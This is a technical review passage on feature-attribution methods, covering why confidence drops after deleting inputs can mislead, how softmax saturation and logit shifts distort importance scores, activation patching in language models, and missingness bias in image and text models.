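Recent experiments on large language models mostly check whether removing input changes the answer, without measuring confidence. The closest to input reduction is *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026), which shortened a prompt containing worked examples of turning programming requests into logical formulas. It used delta debugging, a method programmers use to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug. Instead of using importance scores, the method tries deleting large pieces first and then smaller ones, and keeps a deletion only if the output stays correct.

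Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, the method removed 65.3% of the examples' characters on average, and between 38.4% and 87.3% in individual runs. The two largest models tolerated the most deletion. The method kept mainly labels and formulas and removed most of the ordinary prose. This is less strange than answering "did", because the method shortened only the examples of how to translate and left the requests that the model had to translate complete.

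Rewriting can shorten prompts even further. In *Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026), language models condensed long prompts to between 4% and 25% of their length on average, and the answers stayed similar in meaning by an automatic measure. This is weak evidence about models' confidence in nonsense, because a good summary can keep a prompt's meaning.

Deleting words by a fixed rule, by contrast, lowers accuracy. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, gave eight models questions from five benchmarks with certain kinds of words removed. The mildest version dropped words such as "the", "of" and "and", and the harshest kept at most 15 nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell as more words were removed, in the worst cases to below 10%. The random claims in the fact-checking experiment had a similar effect. Models don't generally cope with missing words. They keep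 their answers under input reduction and delta debugging because these methods search for deletions that leave the answer unchanged.

Shortcuts remain a problem in current models. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, generated by a program called CLADDER. When they removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, the questions no longer had a valid solution, yet the models' accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Many of the questions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text, and a simple classifier using surface features got 87% right. But deleting seemingly incidental tokens could change the models' answers dramatically.

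Questions about images give a similar result. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark when it received no image. These accuracies include lucky guesses.

A model can also answer an incomplete question correctly by inferring what is missing, rather than by using a shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models saw only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. On ARC, a science test, the models correctly guessed the missing question in their written reasoning in 83% of the cases they got right, but in only 9% of those they got wrong. High confidence is reasonable when a model can reconstruct the deleted words. A word may then receive a low importance score only because the rest of the text makes it easy to guess.

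Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, measured confidence as the share of ten replies that gave the most common answer, rather than as a softmax probability. He asked GPT-4o mini each of 400 SQuAD questions ten times with all, half, 30%, 10% or none of the paragraph. In 148 cases where the answer clearly depended on the paragraph, confidence fell from 1 with the full text to 0.52 with none, while accuracy fell to 0.05. This group excludes the questions on which the model was most confidently wrong. For example, without the paragraph, it almost always answered that AFC stands for "Asian Football Confederation", although the paragraph was about the American Football Conference.

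Irrelevant words can also have too much influence on token probabilities. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted single words from the reasoning that four models had written and recorded how the probabilities of the next word changed. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, became the most likely next word. When asked, the model predicted that the deletion would make no difference.

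The models denied the influence of 10.7% to 79.7% of the words whose deletion changed the most likely next word, depending on the model and benchmark. Human judges agreed that 87% of a sample of 150 of these words were superfluous to the reasoning. Leave-one-out would credit such words with a real effect on the output, even though they contribute no evidence. The effect may be small in many cases. In one example, "complete" and "significant" were only 2.3 percentage points apart to begin with, so a slight shift was enough to swap them.

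## How does the softmax function itself distort a confidence drop?

The softmax function turns equal changes in the logits into unequal changes in probability. A word that contributes a lot to the logits can get a tiny importance score when one class has nearly all the probability and a large score when the probability is split between classes. With three or more classes, a class's probability can also change while its own logit stays the same. Better calibration would not remove these effects, because they come from the shape of the function. Researchers can avoid some of them by using a different output, but each alternative measures something slightly different.

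### Why evidence barely shows near certainty

With two classes, the probability depends only on the margin m, which is the logit of one class minus the logit of the other:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−m)]

Suppose a word in a film review adds 3 to the margin in favour of "positive". If the full review has a margin of 8, deleting the word reduces the margin to 5 and the probability of "positive" from 0.9997 to 0.9933, so the word's leave-one-out importance is 0.006. If the full review has a margin of 2, deleting the word reduces the margin to −1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.27, so its importance is 0.61. The second score is almost 100 times the first, although the word adds 3 to the margin in both cases.

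The slope of the curve explains the gap. Differentiating p with respect to m gives

dp/dm = exp(−m) / [1 + exp(−m)]² = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and only 0.001 when p is 0.999. Researchers call this flattening saturation. In the extreme case, probabilities round to exactly 1, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Saturation affects gradient methods even more because they use the slope at the full input. For the first review, they would estimate a drop of 0.001 instead of 0.006.

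A perfectly calibrated model would behave the same way. If its probabilities are right, about 1 in 3,000 reviews like the first one are negative, and about 1 in 150 are negative once the word is deleted. The drop of 0.006 correctly measures the change in the probability that the review is positive. But it is a poor measure of the evidence the word supplied, because deleting the word divides the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 20 in both reviews.

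With two classes, the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], equals the margin, so deleting the word lowers it by 3 in either review.

Log-odds can also show that saturation did not cause a low importance score. When Feng and colleagues deleted "Broncos" from the question about the Super Bowl, the log-odds of the answer's first and last words changed by only about 0.25 and 0.10. Both the probability and the log-odds of the answer barely changed, so saturation cannot explain why "Broncos" looked unimportant.

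### Two words that cover for each other

Saturation can hide two important words at once. Suppose a review contains two words of praise that each add 6 to the margin, and the rest of the review contributes −2:

| Words of praise present | Margin | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 0.99995 |
| Either one | 4 | 0.982 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.119 |

Each word has a leave-one-out importance of 0.018, so neither would look very important in a heatmap. Yet deleting both lowers the confidence by 0.88 and changes the prediction to "negative". Deleting either word alone lowers the margin by 6, and deleting both lowers it by 12.

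Methods whose scores must add up to the total change in the output have a related problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes DeepLIFT, gives an example in which the margin is the sum of two inputs. With both inputs at zero, the probability is 0.5. If the first input is 50 and the second is 0, the probability is almost 1, and the first input's score is the whole rise of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each input's score is 0.25. The first input contributes twice as much to the margin as before, but its score has halved. DeepLIFT therefore computes scores for the logit instead of the probability.

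Changing the scale helps only with redundancy that softmax creates. Suppose a network responds only to the strongest word of praise in a review. If two words are equally strong, deleting one would not change the margin, so every measure of the output would assign that word zero importance.

The two sources of redundancy can occur together. In the earlier Shapley example, the first word of praise added 0.30 to the probability of "positive" and the second only 0.10. If the second had added as much to the log-odds as the first, it would have raised the probability by 0.14. The curve explains most of the difference between the two words, and the way the network combines them explains the rest.

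### When another class moves

A class's softmax probability depends on the other classes' logits as well as its own. Suppose a photograph shows a cat beside a dog, and the network's logits are 2 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. Covering the dog changes only the dog logit, which falls to 0. This raises the probability of "cat" from 0.47 to 0.79. Measured by the drop in confidence, the pixels showing the dog therefore have an importance of −0.32 for "cat".

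A class's probability can rise even when its own logit falls. If covering the dog also hid part of the cat and lowered the cat logit to 1.5, the probability of "cat" would still rise to 0.69.

*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on interpretable classifiers, derives the general rule. For a small change in the input, with Δz_k as the resulting change in the logit of class k,

Δp_c ≈ p_c × [Δz_c − Σ_k p_k Δz_k]

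The sum is the average logit change across all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A feature raises the probability of class c only if it raises that class's logit by more than this average. A patch of fur that adds 1 to the "cat" logit and 2 to the "dog" logit can therefore lower the probability of "cat".

Whether this is a distortion depends on the question. A visible dog counts against "cat" if the question is why the network chose "cat" over the other labels, but the dog should score zero if the question is which pixels look like a cat to the network. Simonyan and colleagues had the second question in mind when they avoided using the softmax output to generate images typical of a class.

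However, explaining a class's logit by itself can hide how that class differs from others. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) examined a photograph of a zebra and an elephant using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a class's score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. The maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were the same, highlighting both animals. A contrastive version, which compares the chosen class with the others, highlighted only the zebra for "zebra".

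The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports a similar result for an image of a train. Both the locomotive and the carriage contributed positively to the raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive's contribution became negative when the researchers explained a ratio of class probabilities instead. A reproduction study, *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), found that starting from the softmax output is a simple way to get such contrastive maps. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to avoid this dependence on competing classes, but it is useful for explaining why the model chose one class over the others.

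### Why a single logit is not enough

A logit does not saturate, and it ignores the other classes, so it may look like the obvious replacement for probability. Its weakness is that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this number can depend on the input. Let g(x) be any function of the input x, and add it to every logit:

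exp(z_c + g(x)) / Σ_k exp(z_k + g(x)) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The factor exp(g(x)) cancels, so the new network gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input and has the same training loss. But the gradient of each logit has changed by the gradient of g, which could be anything.

Deleting a word can change a class's logit without changing its probability. Suppose one network gives a review logits of 3 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", whether or not the word "plot" is present. A second network adds 5 to both logits when "plot" is present, so its logits are 8 and 5 with the word and 3 and 0 without it. Both networks give "positive" a probability of 0.95 with or without the word. Measured by the drop in the "positive" logit, the importance of "plot" is 0 in the first network and 5 in the second. The difference between the two logits is always 3, so measuring the change in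 that difference correctly gives "plot" a score of 0 in both networks.

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem on images in *How to Probe*. They built two versions of a network's final layer that made identical predictions, and explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation. The test images were grids of photographs from different classes. With one version, 65.7% of the positive importance fell on the photograph of the right class, and with the other, 11.9% did.

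*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates that someone could exploit this by altering a network so that heatmaps based on logits point to the wrong place, while the network's probabilities, and heatmaps based on them, stay the same.

Both of these networks were built to make a point, and ordinary training might still produce sensible logits. Logit-based maps of trained networks tend to highlight recognisable objects, and Srinivas and Fleuret asked why, since the loss does not require it. They suggested that a logit can also be read as a measure of how typical an image is of its class. Training a network to make this reading more accurate improved its gradient maps, and training it to make the reading less accurate worsened them. If they are right, a fall in the logit after pixels are removed partly shows that the image has become less typical. They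 therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy as well as, or instead of, logits in tests that remove pixels.

Training may also make the problem worse. Gairola and colleagues found that networks whose final layer was trained with cross-entropy often gave diffuse maps that failed to pick out the object. They suspected this was because the same amount, g, can be added to every logit without changing the cross-entropy loss. They retrained the final layer with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, using a loss that penalises raising the logits of wrong classes and so removes this freedom. The maps became consistently better at locating objects across several explanation methods.

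A remedy that takes less computation is to subtract the contribution common to all classes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, does this by subtracting the average weight across classes from each class's weight in the final layer. A feature that contributes equally to every logit then gets a score of zero. The same problem affects class activation maps, which show where in an image a network finds the features of a class. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows that a shift shared by all classes can exaggerate a feature in the map without changing any probability, and *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) removes the shift by using contrasts between classes.

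### What each quantity measures

The table compares five outputs on three of the examples above: two reviews in which a word adds 3 to the margin, and the photograph in which the dog is covered. A positive score means the quantity fell.

| Quantity | What its fall measures | Margin 8 to 5 | Margin 2 to −1 | Dog covered, score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Percentage points lost by the class | 0.006 | 0.61 | −0.32 |
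| Log-probability | The factor by which the class's probability shrinks | 0.006 | 1.19 | −0.52 |
| Log-odds | Evidence lost for the class against all the others together | 3 | 3 | −1.43 |
| Single logit | Change in the class's own score, including anything shared by all classes | Could be any number | Could be any number | 0 |
| Logit difference | Evidence lost for the class against one chosen rival | 3 | 3 | −2 against dog, 0 against fox |

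Log-probability saturates near one, as probability does, but not near zero. If a deletion takes the margin from −2 to −5, the probability falls by only 0.11, while the log-probability falls by 2.88. Li and colleagues originally used a different score for word erasure, the relative change in log-likelihood. Deleting the word makes the log-likelihood 20 times as large in the first review and 10 times as large in the second, so their score ranks the word higher in the review where the model is more certain.

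For a single input, leave-one-out ranks words in the same order whether it uses probability, log-probability or log-odds, because all three rise and fall together, but the relative sizes of the scores can change. In the invented review "Thin plot but superb acting", the scores for "but" and "Thin" are 0.08 and −0.06 in probability, but 0.68 and −0.98 in log-odds. A heatmap that shades words by absolute score would therefore make "but" darker if it used probability and "Thin" darker if it used log-odds.

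Log-odds also have drawbacks. They give a lot of weight to the difference between confidences of 0.9997 and 0.9933, which nobody could check without thousands of similar predictions. If the logits are inflated, log-odds are too. For example, if late training doubles every logit without changing a prediction, every score measured in log-odds also doubles.

The scale also matters when removing a feature means averaging over the values it might have had. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the average log-odds generally differ from the log-odds of the average probability. In its example, a model's log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4 once a feature is missing. The average log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. But the two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average to 0.74, or 1.05 in log-odds. If the model's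 probabilities are correct, 0.74 is the right probability, so a researcher who wants scores in log-odds should average the probabilities and then convert.

### Attributing a language model's answer to its sources

For language models, the choice of measure depends partly on the length of the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tries to find which parts of a supplied text lead a model to give a particular response. It removes random sets of sentences from the text and records the probability of the original response each time. Like LIME, it then fits a linear model to the results and uses the weights as importance scores.

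ContextCite fits the log-odds of the response instead of its probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that log-odds suit a linear model better because they can take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the response. On the log-odds scale, the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one, so the linear model fitted well after only 32 trials, better than it would have on a scale that saturates.

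A response's probability, p, is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is usually tiny. A response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.005. If removing a source lowers every token's probability to 0.8, p is divided by about 360, but the drop in p cannot exceed 0.005. The log-probability falls by 5.9, which reflects the size of the effect much better. For long responses, log-odds and log-probability are almost equal because 1 − p is close to one. The choice between them matters mainly for short, high-confidence answers.

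Later work has mostly kept these measures. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses log-odds when fitting linear models of this kind, for the same reason. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) evaluates methods partly with a test adapted from ContextCite, which measures how far the average log-likelihood of a response falls after removing the highest-scoring passages.

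A better scale does not help when the model can answer without the text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a manual stating that a command works in one version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage barely changes its confidence, so the passage may score near zero even though it supports the answer.

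Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite and three other methods by comparing a model's importance rankings before and after further training on relevant documents. On Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The researchers regard this as a failure because the passages support the answer equally well before and after training. But a lower score could be correct if the goal is to find out what the model relies on. The training may also have changed the model in other ways that affected the rankings.

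### Finding important parts inside a model

Researchers face the same choice of output when they look for important parts of a network instead of important words. A common method is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied in detail in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. A researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal signals. They then run it twice on "The Colosseum is in", the second time replacing one part's signal with the saved one. If the replacement makes the model favour "Paris" again, that part probably helps produce the answer.

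To test how the choice of measure affects where GPT-2 XL appears to process such facts, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of patching at the last token of the subject's name with the total effect at its middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A researcher using probability could therefore conclude that the model processes these facts mainly at the last token, while one using logit difference would see the processing spread much more evenly.

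Probability can also miss parts of a model that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda gave the smallest GPT-2 model sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had identified two attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that make the correct name less likely. In the altered prompts, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, which was too small to reach the detection threshold of about −0.027, while logit difference detected both heads.

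Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Softmax saturates this close to zero, so changes in probability no longer revealed either head, although changes in logit difference still revealed both. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for this reason, and because it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally.

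Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that each part of a language model adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the logits. A part can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but not a fixed number of percentage points to a probability. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

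Logit difference can also be misleading, because it may rise when the right answer's logit rises or when the wrong answer's logit falls. In an altered prompt, the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model and evens out its predictions will raise the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking each answer separately and computing several measures, though they trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

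Whichever output is measured, a model's parts can still be redundant. Some attention heads take over when another stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which these heads compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits, so a head that normally adds 1 would appear to add only 0.3.

### Current practice, and how much the choice matters

Logit difference is now the usual measure in this field. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, which scored entries by logit difference. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses it as its main measure. Some researchers adapt it to the task:

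- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit difference when the right and wrong answers are single tokens, and a difference in probabilities for other tasks.
- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also records the log-probability of each answer, which shows whether one gained or the other lost.
- *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has ten possible answers, so it subtracts the average logit of the other nine from the logit of the original answer.

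Other papers still use probability. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) measures the relative change in an answer's probability. If patching lowers it from 0.90 to 0.05, the effect is (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.05, or 17.

The choice of measure matters little when the change to the model is small, because a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) measured the error of a fast approximation to activation patching and found that the relative errors for probability and log-probability differed by at most 0.03%. Measures also agree in some larger comparisons. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compared logit difference with a measure based on the model's full set of probabilities and found only marginal differences.

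The choice can matter much more for methods that cover a wide range of inputs. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. With the model, questions and method held fixed, he ranked the prompt's tokens by their importance to a generated token's logit, log-probability or probability. Averaged over 120 questions, the rank correlations were:

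| Outputs compared | Rank correlation | Overlap among the five highest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

In the last row, explaining probability can rank the input tokens differently from explaining log-probability, although leave-one-out would rank them identically. At any one point on the path, the two gradients also give the same ranking, because the gradient of p is p times the gradient of ln p. But p changes along the path, so explaining probability gives more weight to the points where the output token is already likely, which can change the order of the totals.

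These correlations show that choosing between probabilities and logits changes the explanation, but they don't show which choice gives the better explanation. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared the two on image classifiers with planted features that a good explanation should identify. Class activation maps tended to work better with probabilities, methods like Integrated Gradients worked better with logits, and results for simpler gradient methods varied. A measure that works well with one explanation method may therefore work badly with another, even on the same network.

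## Does a confidence drop show lost information or an unfamiliar input?

A drop in confidence can show that the model lost information or that the input is unfamiliar, and often it shows both. Researchers cannot remove a feature without replacing it with something else, so the model responds to the replacement as well as to the loss. In one common type of image network, blacked-out patches disturb the predictions so much that importance scores are little better than random. Researchers disagree about whether such scores are wrong, or accurate but easy to misread. The usual tests of explanations also remove features, so they have the same problem.

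### Why a feature cannot simply be absent

An image network that accepts 224 × 224 pixels needs a value for every pixel. Setting a patch to zero replaces it with black, which the network has learned to associate with things such as night skies and black cats. Text models accept sentences of different lengths, so a word can be deleted, but this can still leave an unnatural sentence.

Researchers therefore choose among several imperfect replacements:

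| Method | What the model receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter sentence | The grammar breaks and later words change position |
| Zero or mean values | Black or grey pixels, or a word vector of zeros | The replacement has a meaning, and a patch also has edges and a shape |
| Blurring | A smeared version of the region | Some of the information remains |
| Mask token | A special symbol in place of the word | The classifier may never have met the symbol in its own training |
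| Attention masking | The whole sentence, with the other words unable to draw on the hidden one | The sentence has a gap of a kind that training did not include |
| Averaging over replacements | Many versions of the sentence, each with a plausible word in the gap | The result depends on a second model's guesses, which may restore the original word |

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) describes several of these faults in images. The sharp border of a grey patch can activate edge-detecting filters. The patch's shape can reveal what it covers, since a grey area with the outline of a dog still suggests a dog. Blurring changes the image less abruptly, but if a network is robust to blur, its confidence may barely change even when it relies heavily on the blurred region. Image generators can fill a gap with realistic content, but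 they will most likely fill a gap over a dog's snout with another snout.

### Averaging over plausible words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, tried to make the replacements realistic. They used BERT, which learned in pretraining to guess hidden words, to estimate how likely each word v is to fill the gap. They then averaged the classifier's probabilities over these words:

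p(y | x without x_i) = Σ_v p(v | the other words) × p(y | x with v in place of x_i)

This is a practical version of the ideal removal that Covert and colleagues argued for. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues skipped any with a probability below 0.00001. A word's score is the fall in log-odds when the word is removed this way.

One of their examples is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowered this by 0.089, to 0.890. BERT gave "a" a probability of 0.009 in that position and "not" only 0.002. The classifier's probability of a positive rating was 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not". If BERT gave the comma the remaining 0.989, the classifier's average probability, weighted by BERT's probabilities, would be 0.978, a drop of only 0.001.

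The same pattern held across 500 film-review sentences. Words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when Kim and colleagues replaced each word with the padding symbol. On another 100 sentences, an average of 72% of the words tagged as positive were among the ten highest-scoring words, up from 64%. These tests assume that the classifier treats words as people do, which is part of what people use explanations to find out.

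Averaging also lowers the score of any word that is easy to guess. In the invented review "Thin plot but superb acting", deleting "superb" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.41. Suppose BERT gives "superb" a probability of 0.6 in the gap, and the probability of "positive" averages 0.41 over the other candidates. The averaged probability is then 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.41, or 0.70, and the importance of "superb" falls from 0.49 to 0.20. This score is a fair measure of what the word adds to the rest of the sentence but a poor measure of how much the classifier relies on it, because the word would get the same low score even if the classifier used no other word.

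### Photographs that become crossword puzzles

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by how researchers blank out features rather than by the information lost. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured it by removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared two networks of similar size, painting the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropping them altogether for ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer. A Vision Transformer turns each patch into a token that records its position, and can process whatever tokens remain.

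When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, ResNet-50 labelled far too many of the photographs as mazes, crossword puzzles or cartons. Scattered black squares look something like a crossword, so the network seemed to be classifying the pattern of the squares. The Vision Transformer still spread its predictions about evenly over the classes.

Lost information can't easily explain why ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, most of ResNet-50's new labels had little to do with the original ones. The Vision Transformer tended to switch to a related class. In one example, it relabelled a flatworm as a sea slug.

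Painting the patches in the dataset's average colour, or in random colours, gave similar results to painting them black. Blurring reduced the bias without removing it, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what many completely blurred photographs showed. The type of network mattered more than the type of removal. With blacked-out patches, the Vision Transformer still had much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when the patches' tokens were dropped.

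Jain and colleagues produced LIME explanations of ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The regions LIME ranked as most important agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

They then removed the highest-scoring regions and counted how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, removing the regions chosen by its own explanation changed the prediction no more often than using a different network's explanation or random scores. For the Vision Transformer, its own explanation clearly did best. Missingness bias therefore affected both ResNet-50's explanation and the test used to evaluate it.

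### From "tumor" to "healthy"

Blacking out patches can bias Vision Transformers too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned one to find tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled one scan "tumor", even when given only some of the relevant patches. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". Across the dataset, blacking out patches pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, stayed visible.

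A removal-based explanation of that scan would mark the irrelevant patches as important to the "tumor" prediction, because hiding them made the prediction disappear. A doctor might conclude that the model had found signs of disease in healthy tissue.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after removal. Let p_k be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class k, and q_k the share after random features have been blanked out. Then

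missingness bias = Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k)

This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shares stay the same and grows as they become more different. If a model labels 50% of complete scans and 80% of blanked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. Jain and colleagues had used a related measure, the entropy of the class shares, which falls when predictions concentrate in a few classes.

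Neither measure fully separates the two causes of a drop. Blanking out a tumor should make "healthy" more likely, so some of the shift may be a correct response to lost evidence. The formula can also miss errors that cancel out. If blanking switches ten scans from "tumor" to "healthy" and ten others from "healthy" to "tumor", the share of scans given each label stays the same and the measured bias is zero.

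In tests by Sridhar and colleagues, the common remedy of changing the replacement value had inconsistent effects. Another remedy is to use XGBoost, a method for tabular data with built-in support for missing values, but on two medical datasets it showed more bias when it used that support than when averages replaced the missing values. They propose MCal, which corrects the logits afterwards and leaves the model unchanged.

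### What a drop can prove about one model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that a drop in performance after removal is ambiguous. It may mean that the features were informative, or only that the altered images come from a different distribution than the training images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour and measured the accuracy of ResNet-50:

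| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 76.68% |
| Complete | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

The altered photographs still contained enough information for 63.53% accuracy, but a network that had not been trained on such images could use almost none of it. Hooker and colleagues concluded that a large drop in accuracy without retraining might come from the shift in distribution.

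Hase and colleagues answered that for one trained model the cause is clear, because the researcher replaced some features and that changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

When replacing part of an input lowers a model's confidence, the replacement has both removed information and added something unfamiliar. One way to estimate how much each contributed is to hide the same patches by different methods. Balasubramanian and Feizi ran ResNet-50 so that each layer processed only the visible parts of the image, with the borders filled in from neighbouring values. Without retraining, it kept an accuracy above 70% with half of the patches hidden at random. Accuracy fell much faster when they painted the patches grey or black, although the visible parts were the same, so much of that fall came from the grey or black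 fill.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, give an exact division for averages over a dataset. They measure the value of a set of features S by how much the model's cross-entropy loss falls when it sees S, compared with seeing nothing but replacements. They prove that

value of S = baseline bias + information − calibration error

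The baseline bias is the divergence between the true class frequencies and the model's output when every feature has been replaced. The information term measures how much information the model's output, given only S, provides about the label. The calibration error is measured on that same output.

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 when every word is masked. Its average loss is then 1.20. If revealing the word "the" brings the probability to 0.5 for every review, the loss falls to 0.69. "The" appears to contribute 0.51, although it doesn't help predict whether a review is positive. The information and calibration terms are both zero, and the whole 0.51 is baseline bias, caused by the model's odd response to a fully masked review. This division is defined over a whole dataset and can't be applied to the drop for a single review.

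### What readers expect a score to mean

Hase and colleagues also objected to unfamiliar replacements, but for a different reason. They suggest that people expect an importance score to show how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, the model's output depends heavily on things it did not learn. These include the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and the model's prior, the assumptions built into its design. They call explanations based on such inputs "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

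One example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the mask token and records the drop in confidence. The altered input is always the mask token alone, which the classifier never saw during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two copies trained with different seeds both give "superb" a probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.30 and the other gives it 0.80. The importance of "superb" is then 0.65 in the first copy and 0.15 in the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

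This argument is stronger than Hooker and colleagues' because it holds even when the cause of the drop is clear. But it still depends on a claim about what readers expect, and Hase and colleagues offer no survey to support that claim. An engineer who wants to know how a particular model will behave when a failed sensor sends zeros needs that model's actual response, including any effects of the random seed. The seed also affects what a network learns from ordinary inputs. For example, Carter and colleagues trained two ResNets from different random starts and found that they relied on different pixels. A score that varies with the seed may therefore reflect a real difference between models. The score is misleading when the models treat every real input alike, as with the mask token.

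### Does retraining still explain the original model?

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called remove and retrain, or ROAR. For each explanation method they wanted to test, they

1. scored the pixels of every training and test image,
2. replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour,
3. trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and
4. measured accuracy on the altered test images.

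A good feature-importance method should find the pixels whose removal hurts accuracy most, even after retraining. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third common method all did worse than choosing pixels at random, though all three had seemed to work without retraining. Only two methods clearly succeeded. Both combine many noisy gradient maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

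Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained networks are not the network that produced the explanation. They argued that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds up, it is less safe to conclude that the original network didn't rely on those pixels, because the new network may have found the same information elsewhere in the image.

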